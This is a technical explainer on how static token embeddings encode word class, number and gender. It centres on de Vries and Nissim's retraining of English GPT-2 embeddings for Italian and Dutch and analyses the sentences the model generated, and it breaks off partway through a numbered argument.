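# What Static Token Embeddings in Language Models Encode About Grammar and Meaning

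## Token embeddings and how their contents can be tested

A token embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one token (a word, word part or symbol) inside a language model. The model stores one vector for every token in its fixed vocabulary and retrieves that same vector wherever the token occurs, so researchers also call it a static or lexical embedding. Later layers combine the vectors and add the information that depends on the particular sentence. Researchers have long known that these vectors reflect word meaning; for example, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" lie close together. It is less obvious how much grammar they encode, because word class, inflection, gender and the use of articles are visible mostly in how words combine.

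### From text to vectors and back

A program called a tokeniser splits the sentence "The bank raised its rates." into tokens from the vocabulary. Each word here is common enough to be a single token, and the full stop is another. A rarer word such as "embezzlement" might be split into several tokens. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row of the embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each.

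Context plays no part in this lookup. The row for "bank" is identical in a sentence about interest and in a sentence about a river. The same goes for grammar: "rates" is a plural noun here and a verb in "she rates the film highly", and both sentences start from the same row. (Many vocabularies do hold separate tokens for "bank" with and without a preceding space, and for "Bank" with a capital, so one word can own several rows. Each token still has exactly one.)

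Some models, such as GPT-2, then add a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. Others leave the embedding unchanged and account for the distance between tokens later, in the attention computation.

The vectors now pass through the transformer layers, each of which combines attention, which moves information between tokens, with a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives the update in one line:

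hᵢ(j) = hᵢ(j−1) + g( h₁(j−1), …, hᵢ(j−1) )

Here hᵢ(0) is the looked-up row for token i, hᵢ(j) is the vector after layer j, and g is what the layer computes from that token and the ones before it. After the first layer, the vector for "bank" is a contextual representation, because it depends on the tokens before it. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the original row remains one term of the sum through the last layer.

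The output matrix, at the top of the model, has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the last hidden vector with each of these vectors to score every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Many models store the output matrix separately from the input embeddings, but models with tied embeddings use the same table for both.

To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

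cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σ uₖvₖ / ( √Σuₖ² · √Σvₖ² )

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors doesn't change the result, which depends only on direction. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, and perpendicular vectors score 0.

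### How grammar gets into a vector without context

The embedding matrix starts as random numbers, so any grammar it encodes comes from training, which adjusts the numbers a little at a time to give the actual next token a higher probability. Suppose "dog" follows "the" in the text. The row for "the" is still part of the sum that reaches the output matrix, so moving that row towards the output vector of "dog" raises the score of "dog". Training makes this change along with many others. Elsewhere in the text, "the" is followed by other tokens, such as "house" or "old", and over a whole corpus its row drifts towards a weighted average of the output vectors of everything that follows it. Much the same tokens follow "a" and "my", so the rows for those words drift in much the same direction as the row for "the".

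Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, derived this from the equations of gradient descent. Write e(s) for the embedding of token s, u(s) for its output vector and r(s) for its frequency. Then, approximately:

change in e(s) = r(s) · Σₜ P(next token is t | s) · u(t) + remainder

change in u(s) = r(s) · Σₜ P(previous token is t | s) · e(t) + remainder

The remainder covers the model's current predictions and higher-order terms. If the input and output tables are separate, the tokens that follow s shape its embedding and the tokens that precede it shape its output vector. If the embeddings are tied, both sums act on a single vector. Either way, tokens with similar surroundings receive similar updates, and a word class is to a large extent a set of words with similar surroundings. For example, nouns come after articles and adjectives, and determiners come before nouns.

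To test the derivation, Yao and Xu trained small 12-layer models of the Qwen2.5 design on five parts of the Pile, a public text collection. For the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each part, they compared the cosine similarities between embeddings with those between next-token distributions. The two agreed, most closely for pairs of tokens with very similar embeddings. In the mathematics data, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" occur as denominators, usually followed by "*" or ")", and their embeddings are close together. The token "/e" is spelled like them but never occurs in that data, and its embedding lies apart from theirs, so the similarity came from where the tokens occurred rather than how they are spelled.

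Embeddings first reflect which tokens tend to come next, and later also reflect the wider context. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, followed a 0.7-billion-parameter model through 36 billion tokens of training. The match between embeddings and next-token distributions rose sharply from near zero, peaked early, and then fell to a steady level above zero. From then on, a richer statistic that also records which other tokens occurred earlier in the text accounted for much of the embedding geometry. This happens because the direct route from embedding to output matrix dominates the updates at first, but once attention passes on more information, the updates to a token's embedding also depend on the wider context. The test covered only the 200 most frequent tokens, so it provides little evidence about rarer nouns and verbs, and the theory behind it assumes that training starts from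 very small random weights.

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) computed a measure they call interchangeability, which is high for two frequent tokens that tend to have the same tokens before them. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the words most interchangeable with "they" include "she", "he" and "it". For "happy" they include "sad", "excited" and "scared", and for "wanted" they include "saw", "had" and "asked". The words in each group share a grammatical class (pronouns, adjectives or past-tense verbs), and those listed for "happy" are also related in meaning, since they all describe feelings. These lists come from corpus counts, and the small model in the study has no separate embedding matrix, so they show what training could pick up but not how much of it ends up in the embeddings.

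Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, reached a similar result from the output side. Their "word embeddings" are rows of the output matrix. They built a table recording which words ever follow which contexts, and argue that training drives the output vectors towards the table's main dimensions. They tested this on 1,000 words of TinyStories and 10,000 contexts of two to six words. Human readers could not make sense of single dimensions, but they could make sense of combinations of five to seven, which separated past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. They attribute the mainly grammatical groups to the small sample and simple contexts.

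That remark fits an older finding about word vectors. Before transformers, programs such as word2vec and fastText learned one vector per word by predicting the words around it, within a window whose width the researcher chose. Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019), in *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, trained fastText on English Wikipedia with windows from 1 to 15 words. For 6,407 words that are only ever nouns, 2,784 adjectives and 1,460 verbs, they counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours shared its word class. With one of the two training methods, widening the window from 1 to 15 words cut the share from 79% to 70% for nouns, from 72% to 48% for adjectives and from 55% to 41% for verbs. The other method gave the same pattern. FastText also uses letter sequences, so shared endings may explain some of the same-class neighbours, but they can hardly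 explain the decline.

*Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations* (2014) shows how the nearest neighbours of "Baikal" change with window size. With a window of one word, they are other lakes, which could replace it in a sentence. With a window of ten, they are words connected with that particular lake. Using parse trees to define context makes neighbours more grammatically alike. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) notes that when a word's context is the words it depends on or governs, the resulting groups even share an inflection.

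The side of the window also matters. In *Principal Word Vectors* (2020), preceding words separated syntactic classes better than following words did. If this carries over to language models, output vectors should show word class more clearly than untied input embeddings, because preceding tokens shape output vectors most directly. A language model's direct route from input to output acts like a window of one word on one side, but attention widens it, so the window has no fixed size.

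A token's embedding does not record the word order of a sentence. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" retrieve the same rows, only in a different sequence. At most, a single vector can record which neighbours usually surround a token, such as an article before it or an adjective after it. An experiment on BERT, a 2018 Google model that uses context on both sides of a token, supports this. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of four types of construction a sentence contained, using the vector of a single token. The classifiers did no better than guessing (25%) at the first layer but exceeded 90% at the second.

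### Readable, used, needed

People often conclude more from experiments on embeddings than the results support, because the phrase "the embedding encodes grammar" can mean three different things. The first is that an outside observer can read a property, such as word class, from the vector. The second is that the model uses that property when predicting. The third, and strongest, is that the model needs it.

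A classifier can sometimes read a property from a model's vectors even though the model doesn't use that property to predict words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier on BERT's vectors, erased the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no classifier beat always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained. Classifiers could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Erasing word class lowered that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions lowered it by only about four points.

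That drop greatly overstated how much BERT uses word class, because erasing hundreds of directions also damages other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with two methods that remove only one direction per class. Accuracy fell to 86.9% with one and 90.2% with the other, while random removal on the same scale had almost no effect. BERT therefore does use word class, but unevenly. Accuracy on determiners fell from 88% to about 21%, while accuracy on verbs did not change. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that BERT also uses a linear encoding of number to make verbs agree with nouns. These results all concern contextual representations. They show that it matters whether a model uses the information that can be read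 from its representations, but they leave open what a model does with its static embeddings.

In a toy example more directly about embeddings, Yao and colleagues trained an attention-only model on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Its embeddings developed a clear mathematical structure, but the model failed at the task because the layers above could not turn that structure into an answer.

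Erasing a property from a finished model shows whether that model relies on it, but finding out whether a model could have managed without it requires a different training run. The evidence from such training is against the claim that models need grammatical information in their embeddings. *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) describes transformers whose input embeddings were derived from the visual shapes of characters and stayed fixed during training, so they held no learned meaning. The models still acquired semantic abilities. In the modular addition task, fixed random embeddings even beat trainable ones early in training, since random vectors at least keep the tokens distinct. A transformer can evidently build word class in its layers if the input does not supply it, though layers trained together with grammatical embeddings may come to depend on them.

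### Three kinds of test

The simplest test lists a token's nearest neighbours, the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. It needs no training or labels, and anyone can judge the result. But cosine similarity combines all the dimensions into one score, so the strongest differences mask the rest. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that in six modern models, from 135 million to 671 billion parameters, embeddings cluster with typographic variants of the same word, and concluded that morphology (the forms of words) does not reside in the embedding table. Neighbour lists are not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose that 760 of a vector's 768 numbers reflect spelling and topic, and the other eight reflect whether the word is singular or plural. Those eight would barely affect the neighbour list, but a method that looked for them could find them easily.

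One such method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a token's label, such as noun, verb or adjective, from its embedding. The researcher labels a few thousand tokens, trains the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. The two sets must not overlap because each token has only one vector, so the probe could memorise its label. Ambiguous tokens such as "rates", which can be a noun or a verb, are a problem because each vector is given only one label. A good score shows only that the property can be read from the embedding. A flexible probe can also do well on arbitrary labels, so careful studies report selectivity, the difference between accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on arbitrary ones. Some properties are much easier to read than others. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that linear probes on fastText vectors recovered word class better than the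 other syntactic features, most of which had little direct relation to the vectors.

The third approach is to replace the embeddings and examine what the model then writes. The researcher freezes the transformer layers, discards the embedding matrix and trains a new one from scratch, often on another language. Any change in the model's behaviour must then come from the relearned embeddings (and, with tied embeddings, from the output matrix that changed with them). This tests what the model can use, since the layers have to work with whatever the new vectors provide. However, a correct sentence depends on both the new vectors and the old layers, and the text alone seldom shows which of them supplied the grammar. Probing the new vectors directly can help. *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) started from models trained on artificial languages, retrained only their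 embeddings on English, and probed the new vectors for word class and other simple features. Every probe beat chance, though embeddings from a model trained on English throughout did better. The frozen layers had never processed English, so the information about English word classes must have come from the English text, through the prediction task.

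## English GPT-2 with new Italian and Dutch embeddings: training and translation check

In *As Good as New*, de Vries and Nissim (2020) replaced the embedding matrix of English GPT-2 with an Italian one and, in a separate run, a Dutch one, keeping OpenAI's trained transformer layers unchanged. They wanted to build models for the two languages with little compute. Their method also tests how much knowledge of Italian and Dutch the new embeddings can supply, because the transformer layers had been trained on almost entirely English text.

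### Relearning the embeddings

GPT-2's original vocabulary suits English and splits Italian and Dutch words into many small fragments, so De Vries and Nissim first switched to a new vocabulary of 30,000 tokens for each language. They took the Italian one from an existing Italian model, GePpeTto, and built the Dutch one from their Dutch training text. They then created an embedding matrix with a row of random numbers for every token. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per row, which gives about 23 million numbers to learn.

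Next they froze the 12 transformer layers and trained the new matrix on next-token prediction, using roughly 13 gigabytes of text per language (Wikipedia and web pages for Italian; Wikipedia, books and news for Dutch). Training continued until the loss on held-out text stopped falling, which took one or two passes through the data. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the new matrix's 23 million numbers also served as the output matrix.

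Freezing the layers protects them from the large errors that random embeddings cause at first. If the layers could change too, training would adjust them in response to noise and might destroy what they had learned from English. Freezing saves little computation per step, because gradients still have to be backpropagated through every layer to reach the input embeddings.

The idea came from earlier work on BERT. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a BERT-style model on English, froze its layers and learned new token embeddings from text in a second language. They then trained the English model on a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and swapped in the second language's embeddings to test it in that language. On the sentence-judging task, the simplest variant of this method averaged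 67.8% over 15 languages, against 71.1% for models trained on English and the other language together.

Grammar transferred less well. Artetxe and colleagues tested this in the reverse direction. They trained models on 11 languages, gave each model relearned English embeddings, and had it choose the right verb form in English sentence pairs such as "the farmers work" and "the farmers works". Guessing gives 50%. The models with relearned embeddings averaged 62.7%, compared with 86.5% for a model trained normally on English. They scored 76.5% on simple sentences but only 55.0% when a relative clause separated the subject and verb ("the farmers that like the mayor work"), where the normal model scored 91.6%.

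One of the 11 languages was English, and English layers with embeddings relearned on English text scored only 58.2%, below the average, so most of the loss can't come from using layers trained on a foreign language. Relearning embeddings from random numbers lowered the score by itself. The figures are rough, since each model was trained only once, on just three million sentences (the Russian layers, oddly, did best, at 73.6%). On a test of word senses, the transferred models were about as good as the English one, which suggests that relearned embeddings can work well for meaning but badly for agreement.

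### Perplexity in Italian and Dutch

With relearned embeddings, the small GPT-2 had a perplexity of 44.2 on Italian test text and 48.9 on Dutch. A perplexity of 44 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 44 equally likely tokens. A model that gave all 30,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 30,000. Because the test texts differ, the two figures can't be used to compare how well the model predicts Italian and Dutch.

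The same method failed with the medium GPT-2, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per embedding. Its perplexities were 81.2 for Italian and 185.0 for Dutch, much worse than those of the smaller model. De Vries and Nissim suspect that they stopped training too early or that it had settled on a poor solution. In the first version of the paper, from December 2020, they add that they ended the Dutch run after two days.

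For Italian, de Vries and Nissim compared the English model with new embeddings to GePpeTto, a model the size of the small GPT-2 that De Mattei, Cafagna and colleagues had trained from scratch on the same Italian text (*GePpeTto Carves Italian into a Language Model*, 2020). On de Vries and Nissim's test data, GePpeTto's perplexity was 106.8, more than twice that of the English model.

That comparison probably makes the relearned embeddings look better than they are. Perplexity depends heavily on the test text and on how much context the model receives. For GePpeTto, De Mattei and colleagues had measured perplexities of 45.4 on news and 84.6 on social media, while de Vries and Nissim measured 80.8 and 179.5 on the same genres. De Vries and Nissim also gave GePpeTto at most 100 tokens of context, as in its training, but gave their own models 128. Italian readers rated sentences from the two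 models about equally.

A second comparison gives more direct evidence that freezing the English layers at first helped. When de Vries and Nissim trained all the small model's weights from the start, perplexity was 193.2 for Italian and 219.3 for Dutch. When they trained the embeddings first and then unfroze the layers, for the same total time, it was 42.5 for Italian and 39.6 for Dutch.

Unfreezing the layers at the end lowered perplexity by 4% for Italian and by 19% for Dutch. The paper recommends this step so that the new model learns differences in syntax, which implies that the embeddings had not supplied all the grammar. However, perplexity can also fall because the model learns more about words and topics, so the size of the drop does not measure how much grammar was missing. De Vries and Nissim also did not try frozen layers with random weights, a test that would have shown how much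 of the 44.2 and 48.9 depended on the layers' knowledge of English.

### How developers adapt models now

Few developers would freeze the layers today. Nissim (2026), in *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About*, says that Italian models are usually made by training an English-centred model to follow Italian instructions, many of them machine-translated. The main exceptions are models trained from scratch on large amounts of native text, such as Minerva for Italian and GPT-NL for Dutch. Other developers continue training an existing model on text in the new language. Vanroy (2024), in *Fietje*, did this with 28 billion tokens of Dutch and found that newer small multilingual models were already overtaking models made specially for Dutch.

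When developers change a model's vocabulary, they rarely start the new tokens' vectors as random numbers. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) lists nine alternatives, including averaging the vectors of the fragments into which the old vocabulary splits a new token, copying the vector of a similar old token, and using a bilingual dictionary. In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) added 25,600 Hindi tokens to a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model, got the best results from averages of fragments, and then trained all the parameters. In *Optimizing LLMs for Italian*, Moroni, Puccetti and colleagues (2025) also trained all the parameters when they adapted the English-centred models Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *TokAlign++* (2026) trains only the embedding and output matrices in its first stage, which prevents a sudden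 rise in the loss.

The frozen method has also performed worse than alternatives in direct comparisons. Ostendorff and Rehm (2023) note in *Efficient Language Model Training through Cross-Lingual and Progressive Transfer Learning* that WECHSEL, which starts from dictionary translations and trains every layer, outperforms it. *Embedding structure matters* (2023) applied the frozen method to XLM-R, a multilingual model, and the adapted model performed much worse than unadapted XLM-R. A likely reason is that XLM-R's embeddings for different scripts occupy different regions of the embedding space, and vectors that start out random never reach the right region.

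The older method, from de Vries and Nissim, is still more informative about what embeddings encode. They started the new vectors as random numbers and used no dictionary or translated text, so any likeness to the English vectors arose in training. If Italian vectors instead start as mixtures of English ones, some of the likeness is there before training.

### One space for three languages

Embeddings from two separately trained models are not directly comparable, because rotating all of a model's vectors and adjusting its layers to match would leave its predictions unchanged. Training therefore favours no particular orientation. But when the layers are frozen, new embeddings have to match the orientation those layers already use. Suppose part of GPT-2 detects plural nouns by measuring each vector along a certain direction. That part will respond to the Italian plural "geni" (genes) only if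 the word's vector has a large component along the same direction.

The output side constrains the embeddings in a similar way. When the next word should be "genes", the English layers produce a final vector that scores highly against the English row for "genes". If an Italian context leads the layers to a similar final vector, the row for "geni" has to score highly against it too. English, Italian and Dutch embeddings that work with the same layers should therefore end up in one space, with translations close together.

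De Vries and Nissim tested this expectation by taking English tokens at random and looking up the nearest Italian and Dutch token for each. In slides from 2024, de Vries (2024), in *Evaluation and Adaptation of Language Models for Under-Resourced Languages*, calls the test a "sanity check", which is a fair description of its scope. The paper prints seven examples:

| Class of the English token | English token | Nearest Dutch token | Nearest Italian token |
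|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | clothes | kleren | vestiti |
| Plural noun | genes | genen | geni |
| Plural noun | musicians | artiesten | composi[...] |
| Participle or adjective | satisfied | tevreden | soddisfatto |
| Participle or adjective | permitted | toegelaten | ammessa |
| Adverb | Finally | Eindelijk | infine |
| Conjunction | while | terwijl | mentre |

In a sample of 200 tokens, they judged 85% of the Italian matches and 89% of the Dutch ones to be correct. Dutch is the closer relative of English, so it is tempting to read something into the four points between them. But the sample is too small for that. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n). Assuming 200 tokens per language (the paper does not specify this), the calculation is:

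Italian: √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.025

Dutch: √(0.89 × 0.11 / 200) ≈ 0.022

Difference: √(0.025² + 0.022²) ≈ 0.034

The 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 times 0.034, or about 6.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a Dutch lead of 10.6 points to an Italian lead of 2.6. With 100 tokens per language, the margin would be over nine points. These margins assume the two samples are independent. If both languages shared the same English tokens, as they do in the printed examples, the margin could be narrower, but calculating it would require the individual verdicts. De Vries and Nissim asked for a more thorough study before anyone drew conclusions about related languages, and according to de Vries's slides, there was no meaningful difference between Dutch and Italian.

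The percentages have other weaknesses that a larger sample would not fix. The authors did the judging themselves and knew what they hoped to find. They also accepted word fragments if the meaning fitted. "Composi", the nearest Italian token to "musicians", begins the words for "composer" and "composition", and a strict judge might reject it. The Dutch "Artiesten" means artists or performers rather than musicians.

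The check also has no baseline. A random pick from 30,000 tokens would almost never be a translation, so chance matches are less of a concern than easy ones. Names, numbers and punctuation marks look the same in all three languages and occur in similar contexts. Ostendorff and Rehm found that a German vocabulary of the same size shares 24% of its tokens with English GPT-2's vocabulary. De Vries and Nissim do not report how many of their 200 tokens were easy matches, or how the score varied between nouns, verbs and function words.

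### Grammar in the word pairs

The check was about meaning, but the printed pairs also reflect some grammar. In all 13 pairs that remain after excluding the fragment "composi", the two tokens can belong to the same word class. Conjunctions match conjunctions ("while", "mentre", "terwijl"), and adverbs match adverbs. The Dutch match for "Finally", "Eindelijk", is also capitalized, but the Italian match, "infine", is not.

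Grammatical number also matches. The nearest tokens to "genes" are the plurals "geni" and "genen", although the singulars "gene" and "gen" have nearly the same meaning. All five complete words matched to an English plural noun are plurals. Dutch "kleren" (clothes) has no singular in ordinary use, so it isn't evidence, but the other four could have been singular. If singular and plural were equally likely, all four would be plural one time in 16. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, particularly because some of the singulars may not be single tokens in the new vocabularies.

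Gender is different, because English words like "permitted" don't mark it. Italian has four forms of the word: "ammesso", "ammessa", "ammessi" and "ammesse", for masculine and feminine, singular and plural. The Italian word nearest to "permitted" is the feminine singular "ammessa", while the nearest to "satisfied" is the masculine singular "soddisfatto". "Ammessa" may often occur with feminine nouns in contexts like those of "permitted", or the four forms may be so close together that a tiny difference determined which was nearest. The list doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would compare the four vectors with one another and check whether the change from "ammesso" to "ammessa" resembles the change from "soddisfatto" to "soddisfatta".

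Even a perfect score would leave most of syntax untested, because agreement and word order are relations between tokens and the list contains only isolated pairs. "Geni" lies next to "genes", which suggests that its vector gives the layers much the same information as the English one, probably including that it is a plural noun. But since translations usually share a word class, the list cannot show whether two vectors are close because of grammar or because of meaning. The sentences that the adapted models wrote, some with correct Italian article use and some with gender errors, are better evidence about grammar. Whether translations also become neighbours in models that learn many languages at once is a separate question.

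### From the small model to the medium one

De Vries and Nissim calculated the medium model's Italian and Dutch embeddings from the small model's, instead of training for longer. Both models have the same English vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each English token i has a vector xᵢ of 768 numbers in the small model and a vector yᵢ of 1,024 numbers in the medium model. They looked for a rule that turns every xᵢ into something close to yᵢ, and applied it to the small model's Italian and Dutch vectors. They compared three methods for finding this rule.

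Least squares finds the matrix W that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

minimise Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

W may stretch the vectors in some directions and shrink them in others. Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same sum under the condition that W is orthogonal:

WᵀW = I

Such a matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. W can also be computed exactly as W = U Vᵀ, where U S Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ.

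Without using a matrix, the nearest-neighbour method finds the k English tokens closest to each Italian or Dutch token in the small model, then adds up their vectors from the medium model, weighted by distance. With k = 1, the new token gets the medium-model vector of its closest English neighbour.

To see how well each method preserved neighbourhoods, de Vries and Nissim calculated the share of each token's 1,000 nearest English tokens that stayed the same after the transformation. They also measured perplexity, first without further training and then, for Dutch, after one pass through the training text.

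| Method | Neighbours kept (Italian / Dutch) | Perplexity, Italian | Perplexity, Dutch | Dutch after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.61 / 0.61 | 8.12 trillion | 5.02 trillion | 52.7 |
| Least squares | 0.56 / 0.56 | 364 | 294 | 47.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 2,764 | 1,102 | 50.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.37 / 0.35 | 20,716 | 11,872 | 56.9 |

Procrustes kept the most neighbours but gave by far the worst perplexity, in the trillions. Assigning equal probability to all 30,000 tokens would have given a perplexity of 30,000, so the model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens and almost none to the right ones. A high overlap of neighbours therefore does not guarantee that the model can use the embeddings.

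De Vries and Nissim do not explain the result, but the two formulas suggest a reason. Suppose a difference of 1 along some direction in the small model corresponds, on average, to a difference of 0.3 in the medium model. Least squares can multiply the difference by 0.3, but Procrustes has to keep it at full size, including any part that has no counterpart in the medium model.

Because the embeddings are tied, such errors also enter the output matrix, which produces the scores that the model exponentiates to get probabilities. If the last hidden vector has length 100 and a token's output vector has length 4, an error of 0.05 in the cosine between them changes the token's score by 20 and its odds by a factor of about 500 million. The same error would barely change a list of the 1,000 nearest neighbours.

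The Hindi experiment by Joshi and colleagues tests the effect of vector length separately from direction. An average of several vectors is usually shorter than the vectors that went into it, so they tried rescaling the new tokens to the typical length of the model's existing Hindi tokens, which leaves directions and cosine similarities unchanged. Rescaling the input vectors did no harm, but when they rescaled the output vectors too, the loss before further training rose from 7.4 to 17.6. Unlike GPT-2, Nvidia's model has separate input and output matrices, and it is far larger and newer, but the result confirms that vectors with identical cosine neighbours can differ greatly in how well they predict text.

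The perplexities of 44.2 and 48.9 are the evidence that the new embeddings worked. The translation check's results of 85% and 89% do not show this on their own, because that check also compared neighbours.

Copying English neighbours can erase grammatical distinctions that English lacks. If "ammesso" and "ammessa" both have "permitted" as their closest English token, the method with k = 1 gives them the same vector, and the model can no longer distinguish masculine from feminine. Least squares generally maps different vectors to different vectors, so it can preserve the distinction. This may partly explain its lower perplexity, though the experiment did not test gender separately.

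Later methods also calculate embeddings from another model. Ostendorff and Rehm compared English models from Meta's OPT family and found that the smallest they compared (125 million parameters) shared on average 54% of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the largest (13 billion). They used a small German model to decide how to mix English vectors for a larger German model, then trained all the larger model's layers. It reached a perplexity of 12.8, against 15.1 for the same model trained from scratch. Moroni and colleagues used least squares with an added offset, Wx + b, which can also shift all the vectors together. After 200 training steps, Mistral-7B adapted in this way averaged 64.0% on six Italian benchmarks. Averaging the vectors of each new token's fragments did as well, at 64.3%, and random vectors for the new tokens were only slightly behind, at 62.0%.

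Further training also greatly reduced perplexity in GPT-2. One pass through the Dutch text lowered it from five trillion to 52.7 for the Procrustes embeddings, while the least-squares embeddings did best, at 47.6. De Vries and Nissim continued training the least-squares embeddings with the medium model's layers still frozen and reached 42.5 for Italian and 44.7 for Dutch, slightly better than the small model. The medium model's layers could therefore handle both languages. The earlier perplexities of 81.2 and 185.0 were higher because training from a random start had failed to find suitable embeddings.

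## The Italian and Dutch sentences GPT-2 wrote: word order, gender and articles

De Vries and Nissim printed six sentences, three in Italian and three in Dutch, that the small GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, using its new embeddings and its unchanged English transformer layers. Sentences like these can show whether a model puts Italian adjectives in the right place or matches an article to its noun, which perplexity can't show because it averages over all tokens. Two of the six are entirely correct. The other four contain mistakes, most of which follow English usage.

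### Three Italian sentences

The shortest Italian sentence has no mistakes. The line below it is a word-for-word translation:

*Il suo nome deriva da un vocabolo arabo.*

the his name comes from a word Arabic

It means "His (or her) name comes from an Arabic word", and it follows two rules that English lacks. Most Italian adjectives come after the noun, so "arabo" follows "vocabolo". Italian also usually puts an article before a possessive, so "his name" becomes "il suo nome", literally "the his name". (Close relatives in the singular are an exception: "my mother" is just "mia madre".)

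An Italian possessive takes its gender from the thing owned, so "suo" can mean either "his" or "her". Here "suo" is masculine because "nome" is masculine. But de Vries and Nissim report that the model sometimes defaults to the masculine singular when it shouldn't. Since both nouns in this sentence are masculine, it is weak evidence about how the model handles gender.

The next sentence has a mistake in an article:

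*L'unico motivo di la mia insoddisfazione fu il fatto …*

the-only reason of the my dissatisfaction was the fact

In Italian, "di" (of) has to merge with a following article, so "di" and "la" become "della", and "di" and "il" become "del". "Di la mia" is wrong in much the way that "a apple" is wrong in English. But the model could sometimes produce the right form. The same sentence continues with "che l'inizio della sua attività" (that the beginning of his or her activity), where it merged "di" and "la" correctly, again before a possessive and a feminine noun.

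English may be the cause. "Of" and "the" are separate words in English, and the layers have learned to predict "the" after "of". To write "della", the model has to produce a form that already includes the article and matches a noun it has not yet written, where English needs only "of".

In the remaining Italian sentence, the mistake is one of gender:

*La prima parte del film venne distribuito in Giappone …*

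the first part of-the film was distributed in Japan

The participle in an Italian passive agrees with the subject. "Parte" is feminine, so the participle should be "distribuita", whereas the English "distributed" has only one form. De Vries and Nissim describe the mistake as a default to the masculine singular. The model may instead have made the participle agree with "film", which is masculine and closer to it than "parte"; "il film venne distribuito in Giappone" would be correct Italian. English speakers make the same kind of mistake, which linguists call attraction, when they say "the key to the cabinets are missing". One sentence isn't enough to tell whether attraction or a masculine default caused the error.

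The sentence ends correctly, with "con l'aggiunta della colonna sonora" (with the addition of the soundtrack). The feminine adjective "sonora" follows the feminine noun "colonna", but "colonna sonora" is the standard Italian term for a soundtrack, so the model could have learned the two words as a fixed pair.

### Three Dutch sentences

Dutch puts adjectives before nouns, as English does, and differs mainly in where the verbs go. One of the Dutch sentences gets this right throughout:

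*Ik heb niets gedaan om mijn moeder te helpen.*

I have nothing done in-order my mother to help

It means "I have done nothing to help my mother". In a Dutch main clause, the finite verb (the one that changes with the subject, here "heb") comes second, and a participle goes towards the end. The object "niets" therefore comes before "gedaan", whereas English has "done nothing". The second half opens with "om" and also puts the verb after its object, so "te helpen" (to help) follows "mijn moeder".

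Another sentence begins just as well:

*Ik kan me niet voorstellen …*

I can me not imagine

This means "I can't imagine". The infinitive "voorstellen" is at the end, and the model included the reflexive pronoun "me" (myself), which the Dutch verb requires and the English one doesn't. Then the sentence goes wrong:

*… dat mensen van mijn generatie zijn zo boos op mij te wachten.*

that people of my generation are so mad at me to wait

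In a Dutch subordinate clause, the finite verb also goes to the end, so the clause should be "dat mensen van mijn generatie zo boos op mij zijn". The model put "zijn" (are) right after the subject, as in English. The last two words, "te wachten" (to wait), don't fit the clause. Dutch uses "op" both for being mad at someone ("boos op mij") and for waiting for someone ("op mij wachten"), so the model may have started one common phrase and finished another.

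The last of the six opens with "In een artikel" (in an article) and the name and year of a journal, and continues:

*… The New York Times schrijft:*

The New York Times writes

In a Dutch main clause, the finite verb comes right after the first phrase, however many words that phrase has. When the clause opens with a phrase like "in an article", the subject therefore follows the verb, as in "schrijft The New York Times". Here too the model kept the English order, with the subject before the verb.

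These sentences contain almost no evidence about Dutch gender, which is visible mainly in the choice between "de" and "het", the two words for "the". The only Dutch definite article in them comes before the journal's half-English title. In the 2024 slides, de Vries rates the output as "quite good but with anglicisms".

### From the sentences to the embeddings

De Vries and Nissim concluded that the embeddings contain syntactic features as well as meaning. Their argument has four steps:

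1. The transformer layers learned from English text and stayed frozen.
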